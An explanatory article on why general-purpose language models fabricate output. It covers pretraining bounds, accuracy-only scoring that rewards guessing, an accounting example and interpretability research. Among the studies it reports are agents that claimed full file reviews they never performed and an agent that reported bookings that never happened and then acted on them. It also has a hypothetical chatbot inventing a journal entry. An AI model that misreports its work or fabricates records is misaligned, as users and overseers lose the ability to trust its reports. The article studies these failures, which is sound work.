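# Fabricated output from general-purpose language models used outside their intended tasks

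## What fabricated output is, and when a task lies outside a model's purpose

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, from the text so far, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on general-purpose models, which developers train on broad text and offer for many uses without specifying and testing them for any one use. People use them to draft letters, write software, keep accounts and prepare professional reports. Some of the output is invented, such as a reference to a book that does not exist or a balance for an account the model had no access to, and it reads just like the accurate text around it. Researchers usually call this hallucination.

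On 11 November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three answered incorrectly (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude said it was an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, the "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials do not match the abbreviation. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None of the chatbots abstained. A person would probably have done so, either by asking where the abbreviation came from or by admitting to not knowing it.

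### How a model produces text

The software first cuts the user's text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, put 1,000 English words at roughly 1,300 tokens. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until a token comes up that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

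p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. No factor measures whether the finished sentence is true. After "The supplier sent the invoice on 14", the name of a month is a very likely continuation whether or not any invoice exists, so a month usually appears. The software draws tokens partly at random, so the invented detail can change from one attempt to the next. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a chatbot that gave three different titles for one researcher's dissertation, all wrong.

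The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) whenever it predicts the next token wrongly. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The text isn't labelled true or false, as OpenAI points out, so the model learns what fluent writing looks like and learns facts only to the extent that the writing reflects them.

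Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples from a particular field, reward answers that human raters prefer, and reward correct results on tasks that a program can score, such as mathematics and code. This removes many false answers, but it can also favour guessing because, as Kalai and colleagues argue, most tests give no credit for abstaining.

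A finished product usually adds tools such as web search or access to a company's records. With search, a chatbot can look up a reference instead of predicting one. Sharpton and colleagues caution that a model can still misread a source it retrieves, so the tools change where errors arise, and users still have to check the output.

### Hallucination, fabrication and ordinary error

OpenAI defines hallucinations as plausible statements that are false. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) also includes content that no external evidence supports, and this broader definition is more useful for work with documents. Under it, a hallucination is output stated with confidence that is false or that the supplied material does not support. A fabrication is a hallucination that supplies a specific thing that does not exist, such as a source, a figure, a transaction or a completed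 action. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) similarly lists "factual fabrication" separately from text that contradicts established knowledge. The made-up footnotes in the accounting firm PwC's publications, reported in *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026), are fabrications.

An ordinary error misstates something real. If a model copies a $1,240 invoice as $1,420, anyone who checks the original will see the mistake. If the model invents an invoice for a delivery that never took place, there is no original to check, and a clerk who cannot find one may reasonably suspect a filing mistake. Neither error does much damage until somebody relies on it, for example by paying the invoice or including the total in a tax return.

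Checking a claim about the world requires an outside source, while a claim about a supplied document can be checked against the document alone. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary of it saying that the regulator rejected the vaccine. A summary can also add a correct fact that the article doesn't support because it never mentions it. This matters to an accountant who has to show where each figure came from.

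Checking a model's claims about work it has done requires a third kind of record, the log of its actions. Such claims come mostly from agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps by opening files, running programs or sending messages. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five jobs that each required reviewing a set of files, and compared the final reports with the logs. The files were few enough for every model to take in, and a single distinctive line from a file was enough to count it as opened. The agents still left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs the agent explicitly claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8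 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

Smyth and colleagues distinguish this "overclaiming" from hallucination because the text the model is working from already contains the evidence against the claim. The explicit claims are still fabrications in the sense above, since they describe a specific review that never happened. The silent reports mislead without inventing anything.

Sometimes an agent relies on its own fabricated output. In a travel-booking test in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent reported payment and reservation steps that never appeared in its tools' output, then created real calendar events from the reservation details.

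Some bodies avoid the word "hallucination". The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "confabulation" for confidently stated false content, and also for output that departs from the input or contradicts earlier output. A footnote says that some commenters object to both "hallucination" and "fabrication" because the words attribute human characteristics to software. HITRUST, which sets information-security standards, avoids "hallucination" because it regards hallucination as often a useful feature of systems that work partly by chance, and confabulation as almost always unwanted. "Confabulation" does not fully avoid attributing human characteristics to software, since it is also a medical term for the way some patients fill gaps in memory with invented events.

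### What makes a task the intended one

A system's intended tasks are those it was designed, documented and tested for. If any of these steps is missing, the task is outside the system's purpose. Card fraud detection is a good example because Tan, Ma and Zhang (2025) tried systems intended for it and systems that were not on the same transactions, in *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs*.

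The purpose-built system used XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees. The researchers trained it on past transactions labelled as fraudulent or legitimate and tested it on ones it had not seen. On one public set of card payments, 92% of the transactions it flagged were fraudulent, and it caught 86% of all the frauds. On another of the four datasets, only 32% of the flagged transactions were fraudulent. A bank can plan around even the lower figure because it knows the rate before it decides how many analysts to hire.

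Tan and colleagues then described each transaction in words to six general-purpose models and asked for a fraud risk from 1 to 5. The F1 score combines the two percentages and reaches 1 for perfect detection. On the first dataset, XGBoost scored 0.89 and the general-purpose models scored between 0.00 and 0.02. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, caught 64% of the frauds, but only about 1% of the transactions it flagged were fraudulent. The models' explanations still read well. In an example from a different dataset, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B rated a fraudulent $12 payment as low risk because small amounts are typical of legitimate purchases and the customer's email provider was reputable. The model made an ordinary error here and did not invent anything.

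These were open-weight models from 2025, which a bank can run on its own computers. The dataset also hides the meaning of its columns, which is a particular handicap for a language model. A stronger model might do much better, but how much better is unknown without a test.

The same model can also be used in a way that is closer to an intended task. When the researchers cut the data to the ten most informative columns and supplied twenty similar past transactions with their outcomes, Gemma 3-12B's score rose from 0.00 to 0.79 with no change to its weights. The researchers had designed a procedure around the model for this job and measured the result, so it makes more sense to ask whether a use is intended than whether a model is.

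### Four ways to be outside it

The clearest case of a task outside a model's purpose is one that nobody has tested the model on. Success on other tasks is weak evidence that it will succeed on this one, because general-purpose models have what Bengio and colleagues call "jagged" abilities, failing at some simple tasks while succeeding at hard ones. For example, a high mark on an accounting exam does not establish how often a model will make errors in a particular company's books.

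In other cases the information the model needs is missing. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, give the example of a model that queries a banking system for a balance and gets back a success code with the characters "#Zx!!" where the number should be. The model would be fabricating if it replied "The current balance is $4,182.30" instead of reporting that the value was unreadable. They also consider it dishonest for the model to blame a restriction that does not exist, because the user then learns nothing about the fault.

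A task may also require near-exact correctness. In bookkeeping, entries are added together, so one wrong entry can make the total wrong. If each of 200 entries has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Other tasks tolerate more error. False alarms are acceptable in fraud detection because an analyst looks at each flag, and a draft letter is still usable if it contains a clumsy sentence.

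Finally, a question may have no valid answer. If a user asks which customer sent a payment that came from the owner's savings, every name on the customer list is wrong. A more complete customer list would not help here, whereas a working connection to the bank would have supplied the missing balance. OpenAI says that some questions are unanswerable whatever the model's size or search tools, but that a model can still abstain from answering them.

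### One month in a small company's books

An imaginary bicycle repair shop can illustrate the accounting terms for records and the checks on them. The shop begins March with $10,000 in the bank, $6,000 of tools and no debts. Its bookkeeper writes down each event as a journal entry, a dated record with equal debits and credits to named accounts. A debit increases what the shop owns or has spent, and a credit increases what it owes or has earned, or reduces what it owns.

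| Date | Event | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Parts arrive, payment due later | Parts $2,400 | Owed to supplier $2,400 |
| 12 March | Customers pay for repairs | Bank $5,000 | Sales $5,000 |
| 20 March | Shop pays rent | Rent $1,500 | Bank $1,500 |
| 28 March | Shop posts a cheque to the supplier | Owed to supplier $2,000 | Bank $2,000 |

The ledger groups these entries by account and keeps a balance for each. At the end of March it shows $11,500 in the bank account, but the bank's own statement shows $13,470. Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same money and explaining every difference. The records differ by $1,970 because the supplier has not yet cashed the $2,000 cheque and the bank has taken a $30 fee that the bookkeeper had not entered. After entering the fee, the bookkeeper can draw up a balance sheet, which lists what the company owns and owes on one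 date. The shop owns $19,870 in cash, unused parts and tools, and owes the supplier $400. The remaining $19,470 is the owner's stake, which includes March's profit of $3,470.

Now suppose the owner gives a chatbot the two bank totals without the list of cheques and asks it to make them agree. The chatbot could abstain and ask for the list, or it could fabricate a journal entry, such as a card payment from a customer on 30 March (debit bank $1,970, credit sales $1,970). The entry's debits equal its credits, the ledger now matches the statement, and profit comes out at $5,470. Sharpton and colleagues warn of the same problem in data extraction, where an invented value can fit the required format perfectly. The ledger and statement would stop matching only in April, when the supplier cashes the cheque.

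If the shop applies for a loan, the lender may want an auditor's opinion on the accounts. The auditor bases it on evidence, here the bank statement, the supplier's invoice and a count of the parts on the shelf. The bank statement shows no deposit of $1,970, so an auditor who checks the entry against it will find that the entry was invented. But auditors don't check every entry. They plan their work around materiality, the size at which a misstatement could reasonably change a reader's decision. With a threshold of, say, $1,000, the extra $2,000 of profit would matter to the lender but the missing $30 fee would not. A lender who used that profit to set the size of the loan would be relying on a sale that never took place.

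## Why training and scoring produce confident falsehoods

Language models would invent some answers even if every sentence in their training text were true. Kalai and colleagues, at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, proved this for models fresh from pretraining, under assumptions that later training can break. They argue that the inventions survive later training because of how developers score models. The paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, after a first version in September 2025. Its argument about scoring is harder to verify than its mathematical proof about pretraining, because it depends partly on how developers behave.

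### Recognising a valid text and producing one

The proof compares writing error-free text with marking existing texts as valid or invalid, and shows that a model that is bad at marking must also be bad at writing without errors.

The proof considers a finite set of plausible texts, which excludes gibberish. The valid texts form the set V, and those with at least one error form the set E. Kalai and colleagues deliberately include every kind of error in E, miscounted letters as well as fabrications. For a text x, p(x) is its probability in the source of the training data, and p̂(x) is the probability that the pretrained model produces it. The proof assumes perfect training data, so p assigns no probability to E. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ assigns to E.

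Now build a marking test. Half of its items come from p, so they are valid. The other half are random texts from E, each as likely as any other. A language model can take this test without further training, because software can compute the probability it gives to any text. The rule is to mark x as valid if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E, and as invalid otherwise. Call the share of wrong marks mis. Theorem 1 is then:

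err ≥ 2 × mis − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ (delta) measures a mismatch between the model and the training data. It equals |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, p̂(T) is the total probability the model gives to T, and p(T) is the probability the training source gives to it. When wrong texts far outnumber valid ones and δ is small, the error rate is at least about twice the rate of wrong marks.

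The factor of two arises because wrong texts make up half of the test. Each of the |E| wrong texts is equally likely within that half, so accepting one adds 1/(2|E|) to mis. The rule accepts a text only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so the same text adds more than twice as much to err.

The rule can also reject valid texts. Let B be the set of all texts that the model rates at or below 1/|E|. Rejected valid texts add p(B)/2 to mis. The probability that the model gives B is within δ of p(B), the probability under the training source. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's probability for B, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. Wrong texts account for the rest, so they add at least p(B) − |V|/|E| − δ to err. This is twice the contribution to mis, minus the two correction terms. Adding up both kinds of mistake gives the theorem.

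The theorem can be checked with one person's birthday, for which there is one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that has never seen the date might give each of the 365 a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the rule marks every date as invalid, including the right one, which makes up half of the test. The rate of wrong marks is therefore 1/2. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero, and the theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 0.99725. The true error rate is 364/365, or 0.99726.

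### Why pretraining leads to calibration

The bound is informative only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. A small δ is a weaker requirement than full calibration because it applies only at the single cut-off 1/|E|.

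Suppose the texts above the cut-off make up 70% of a model's output but only 60% of the training data. Slightly lowering the probabilities of all these texts and raising the others would make the training data more probable under the model. Pretraining optimizes for this, so it shifts the probabilities until the two shares are equal. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of the pretraining loss under this rescaling, so δ is zero at a minimum of the loss if the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

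Calibration doesn't require knowledge. A model that gave every text in the collection the same probability would have a δ of zero and would usually be wrong. A model can avoid errors by giving up calibration. If "I don't know" counts as a valid reply about the birthday, a model that always gives that reply has an error rate of zero. If the training data always give the date, this model's δ is 1, and the bound drops below zero and no longer rules out any error rate. Post-training can reduce errors in the same way.

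### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn spelling patterns from examples and apply them to new sentences, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name or job, so it either has the date from its training data or has to guess. Kalai and colleagues call such facts arbitrary. In their mathematical version, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list, and each training example contains either that answer or an abstention.

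The error rate then depends on how many questions concern facts missing from the training data. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this kind of quantity. If 20 of the 100 birds in a birdwatcher's log belong to species that appear only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. The singleton rate applies this idea to facts. It is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once in the data, not counting abstentions. If the rate for birthdays is 20%, about 20% of further birthday examples from the same source will concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training data.

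For those people the training data hold no information about the date. The proof can therefore treat the date as if someone had picked it at random after training ended, and no algorithm can beat chance on that. Theorem 3 states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and ln is the natural logarithm. |E| is now the number of wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if questions differ. The 2 is there because each question has two valid replies, the answer and an abstention. The term with N allows for luck in which examples ended up in the training data.

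Consider a case with a singleton rate of 0.20, 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration. With 100 million training examples, the theorem subtracts about 0.005 for the valid replies and 0.015 for sampling luck, which leaves a lower bound of about 0.18 on the error rate. With one million examples, the sampling term grows to 0.118 and the bound falls to about 0.08. This drop weakens the guarantee without making the model more accurate.

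Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm that comes close to the bound. It memorises every answer in the training data. On a question it has not seen, it abstains as often as the training source would, and otherwise picks an answer at random. With 100 million birthday examples, its error rate is at most about 0.20. The lower bound is 0.18, so no calibrated model could do much better.

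Most country capitals appear in the training data many times. Their singleton rate is close to zero, so the bound sets no meaningful minimum error rate, and models rarely get capitals wrong. In contrast, the supplier's invoice number for the parts the bicycle shop received on 3 March went into the files of two businesses and probably nowhere else. If a few such invoices did reach the training data, through court filings for example, each would most likely appear once, and the singleton rate for facts of this kind would be close to 1. A six-digit number also has 999,999 wrong values, so a model without access to the shop's files has almost no chance of guessing correctly and can only abstain or fabricate.

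References to books and articles fit this account less well. Authors list their publications on web pages and CVs, and other people cite them, so few references should be singletons, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum rate of fabrication. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

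The trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, is a clear example of a poor model. It predicted each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so the model must give "her mind" the same probability after both, and likewise "his mind". If the two openings are equally common, it goes wrong at least half of the time, however much text it has trained on. Modern models don't have this defect, but they have trouble counting letters because they process text as tokens. Something similar may explain the invented references, but this is still a conjecture.

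### Why guessing pays when only correct answers count

Post-training could teach a model to abstain instead of guessing, and Kalai and colleagues accept that several methods have reduced hallucination considerably. They attribute the remaining hallucination to how models are tested. Developers choose training data, methods and finished models largely by test scores, and most tests give an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer.

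Under that rule, a guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, while an abstention scores 0. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right, however small. Even a model with an internal signal that it lacks the answer scores higher on average if it ignores the signal.

Kalai and colleagues checked how common such scoring is by reviewing four influential leaderboards and the ten tests behind them. Only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave little. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that may contain hallucinations, so "I don't know" could score below a partly invented answer. SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real software bugs, gives a wrong fix the same score as an admission of uncertainty. Many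 of the tests also use language models as graders, and these sometimes accept long answers that are wrong, which further rewards bluffing.

Accuracy scores treat wrong answers and abstentions alike, so they can hide how often a model gives false answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's small model o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini, another small OpenAI model, answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini was more accurate but gave nearly four times as many false answers.

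Calibration error does not measure how often a model gives false answers. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy, based on the confidence a model states with each answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time and have no calibration error. A reader who skipped the confidence figures would see only false answers. Conversely, a model that was always right but always stated 0% confidence would have the worst possible calibration error without ever hallucinating.

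### Penalties and open rubrics

A test can discourage guessing by taking off points for errors. Let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 0 and an error −L, and let q be the chance that the model's best answer is right. The expected score of answering is q − L(1 − q). This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when

q > L/(1 + L)

Call the right-hand side t, the threshold. The effect on an answer that is 60% likely to be right is large:

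| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score of a 60% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −3.0 |

An examiner can produce the same incentives without negative marks by giving a credit of t for abstaining and nothing for an error, since the two systems differ only in scale. If abstaining earns 75% credit, for example, answering makes sense only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

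Human exams have long used penalties of this kind. Kalai and colleagues add a proposal to state the scoring system in the question, which they call an open rubric. They argue that no single penalty suits every question. An invented meaning for an abbreviation does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. A model that is told the penalty can guess when there is none and hold back when it is high. They would rather convert popular existing tests in this way than add more specialised hallucination tests, which seldom appear on the main leaderboards.

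Stating the scoring rubric in the question can change how models rank, even if the rubric doesn't penalize wrong answers. When SimpleQA questions said that only correct answers earn credit and told the model to make its best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its wrong answers also rose, from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the additional answers were right, so abstaining was reasonable on most of those questions, but ordinary accuracy scoring had ranked GPT-5-mini below o4-mini for it.

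### The experiment with four models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would make a known remedy for hallucination look better. They put SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which now have successors. The remedy was a consistency check in which the model answered each question twice, independently, and judged whether the answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. Invented details tend to vary between attempts, so the check catches many of them.

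Each cell below gives the mean score without the check and then with it.

| Model | Rubric not stated, L = 0 | Rubric not stated, L = 1 | Rubric stated, L = 0 | Rubric stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
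| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The left-hand column shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Its score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer rose from 0.05 to 0.28, because its wrong answers fell from about 44% of the questions to about 14%. The check removed about 1,300 wrong answers and 300 right ones. Most people would accept that trade in a work tool, but a developer who wanted a high place on an accuracy leaderboard would leave the check out.

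With the rubric stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. At zero penalty, however, the instructions told the model never to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers. The improvement in that case is unsurprising, because the model had two answers to choose from instead of one.

Most of GPT-5's gain at a penalty of 1 came from the check rather than the wording of the question. Its score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 with only the rubric stated, to 0.28 with only the check, and to 0.30 with both. A test that subtracted points for errors without telling the model would therefore also have rewarded the check. If the model is told, however, it can adjust its behaviour to the stakes, and all four models did abstain more as the threshold rose.

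However, the models didn't abstain enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right, although the question set 75% confidence as the threshold for answering. At a penalty of 9, fewer than 90% were right. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. They used each developer's default settings and did not equalise cost, so the experiment is a poor basis for ranking the four models.

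### How far the argument holds for finished products

The theorems apply to calibrated models fresh from pretraining, which hardly anyone uses. Post-training can make a model abstain where its training data would have supplied an answer. Kalai and colleagues say a model that no longer hallucinates should be poorly calibrated in their sense. The singleton rate therefore doesn't predict how often ChatGPT or Claude will be wrong, but it does identify the kinds of fact that a model can only guess at after pretraining, and so where post-training has the most to correct.

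The proof also assumes that the training data contain questions in the same proportions as users will later ask them. Kalai and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic and expect more errors when the proportions differ. They say that experiments in Miao and Kearns's *Hallucination, monofacts, and miscalibration* (2026) largely confirm the link between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration.

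The claim about scoring has less direct support. The survey of leaderboards establishes what the tests reward, and the experiment shows that an accuracy score would penalize a useful check. Neither trains the same model under two scoring systems and compares how often each version guesses. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below the older o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, which suggests that developers can resist the pressure to maximize accuracy scores. Accuracy scores probably encourage guessing, but how much of the guessing they account for is unknown.

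In practice, users rarely state penalties. The owner of the bicycle shop won't type that a false journal entry is nine times as bad as a correct one is good. Kalai and colleagues concede that questions without a stated rubric are closer to ordinary use, but reply that these could still carry penalties suited to each case. This would test whether a model can judge how serious an error would be without being told, though they expect the harms to be hard to rate. An accounting product could also add the penalty to every request for the owner. But this helps only if the model responds well to high penalties, and the four models in the experiment did not.

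Sorting replies into correct, wrong and abstaining also misses many of the ways people express doubt. "I would guess 1834" is neither a confident claim nor an abstention, and a careful writer may omit a doubtful detail. One-line trivia answers are easy to grade this way, but a set of monthly accounts with forty correct figures and one invented sale is much harder.

### Guessing in late 2026

The best current figures on guessing come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently of their developers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as business, law and health. At its launch, all but three of the models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The October 2026 version has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become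 too easy.

The firm reports a "hallucination rate", and the name invites misreading. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the formula as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions)

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a correct one. Because it excludes correct answers, it doesn't measure how often the model's answers are wrong. It also counts every wrong answer, whether the model invented something or mixed up two real facts.

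Leading models differ widely in how often they guess when they lack the answer. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) added two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Sol at 55% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%.

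The share of all questions that a model gets wrong can be much lower than its hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis also publishes accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together the three figures are enough to work out the approximate breakdown for four models:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
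|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4–5% | 37–38% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it can answer more questions correctly and so has fewer occasions to guess. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, and Fable leads with 67 points to Carbon's 54 and Argon's 46. With a penalty of three points, the same answers would give all three models roughly equal scores. With a penalty of nine, Argon would score about 29 and Fable about −29, though Fable might well abstain more if the questions stated such a penalty.

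A low rate alone is not a reason to choose a model. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, and a model that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero. The rate can also change with the settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's was 4% at medium reasoning effort and 11% at high effort, so a buyer needs to know which setting a published figure refers to.

The Gemini results show that post-trained models can abstain on nearly everything they fail to answer correctly and still answer about half of a hard test, so the pretraining bound doesn't force finished products to guess. Progress elsewhere has been uneven. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September, with slightly higher accuracy. Two months later, the figure rose to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

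Some scoring has begun to change in the direction that Kalai and colleagues recommend. The Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis uses to rank models overall, now includes AA-Omniscience, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. For a model with Carbon's results, one more guess with a chance q of being right adds 10q through accuracy and subtracts 5(1 − 0.89q)/0.42 through the hallucination rate, in the same units. The two are equal at q = 0.58, so a guess on this test raises the model's expected index score only if its chance of being right is above about 58%. The index gives another 10% to HLE-Diamond, a shorter version of Humanity's Last Exam that counts only correct answers, so a guess with any chance of being right still raises the expected score there.

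## What happens when the task is unfamiliar or information is missing

The way models are scored helps explain why they guess, but not why the same model abstains on a question about one person and gives a false answer about another. Interpretability research, which studies the calculations inside a model, partly explains this difference. The models that researchers have examined have an internal signal for whether a name is familiar, and this signal affects whether they abstain. Because the signal responds to the name, a model that has seen a name many times may answer even when it lacks the fact the user wants.

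### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to recognisable ideas, and call them features. One way to find features is to use a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that rebuilds each list as a sum of a few patterns from a large set. Researchers can then strengthen or weaken a feature while the model is running. If the output changes, the feature helped to cause it.

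Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method on Google's small Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. In all four categories, one feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. For example, the first was active on the film title "12 Angry Men" and the second on "20 Angry Men".

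The researchers then asked the chat version of the smallest model 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model declined to answer nearly all of them. When they removed that feature from the model's weights, it declined far less often than usual. Strengthening the feature also affected recall by reducing the attention that later parts of the network gave to the name when looking up facts. The effects were weaker in two larger models, and the researchers had to make large changes, about twice the size of the model's normal internal state.

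In 2025, Anthropic researchers described a fuller mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small 2024 model, in the company's interpretability series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Without the chat format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball", a plausible guess about an unknown person. When a user asked the same thing in a chat, the reply was an apology that the model could find no record of him. The researchers found "can't answer" features that activate on any request in the chat format and "unknown name" features that activate on any name, so the model abstains by default. The name Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress both groups, and the model answers "basketball". When the researchers artificially activated these features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

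### How a half-familiar name leads to a false answer

The same researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Their account of the error has five steps:

1. The chat format activates the "can't answer" features, and the presence of a name activates the "unknown name" features.
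2. Karpathy's name is familiar enough to activate several "known answer" features, though more weakly than Michael Jordan's does.
3. These features suppress the first two groups, and the default abstention fails.
4. Nothing so far has checked whether the model can recall a paper by Karpathy. The name is linked to deep learning, however, which makes the titles of well-known deep-learning papers likely.
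5. The model produces one of those titles.

The paper exists, so this is a hallucination but not a fabrication, though the same steps could end in an invented title. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model abstained, which supports the account. It also abstained without intervention when they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. But the mechanism is only partly understood. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model abstain on Michael Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be far stronger than the features' natural activity.

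Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured the gap between recognizing a name and knowing facts about the person in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion weights. The models' internal activity separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, even in the smallest model. Of 42 famous athletes, the number described correctly in all five attempts was 0 for the smallest model and 19 for the largest. More lenient grading raised these figures to 6 and 33. The small models often identified the athlete correctly but added an invented achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. A third of the 2,520 answers about athletes concerned people who did not exist, but the models abstained only twice and hedged once.

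### Signals that are too weak to stop an answer

Some questions are unanswerable for reasons other than an unknown name. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied three kinds: questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that lacks the answer, and questions that need several documents, one of which is missing. For each question they calculated a margin just before the model produced its first token:

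margin = score of the likeliest token that starts an answer − score of the likeliest token that starts an abstention

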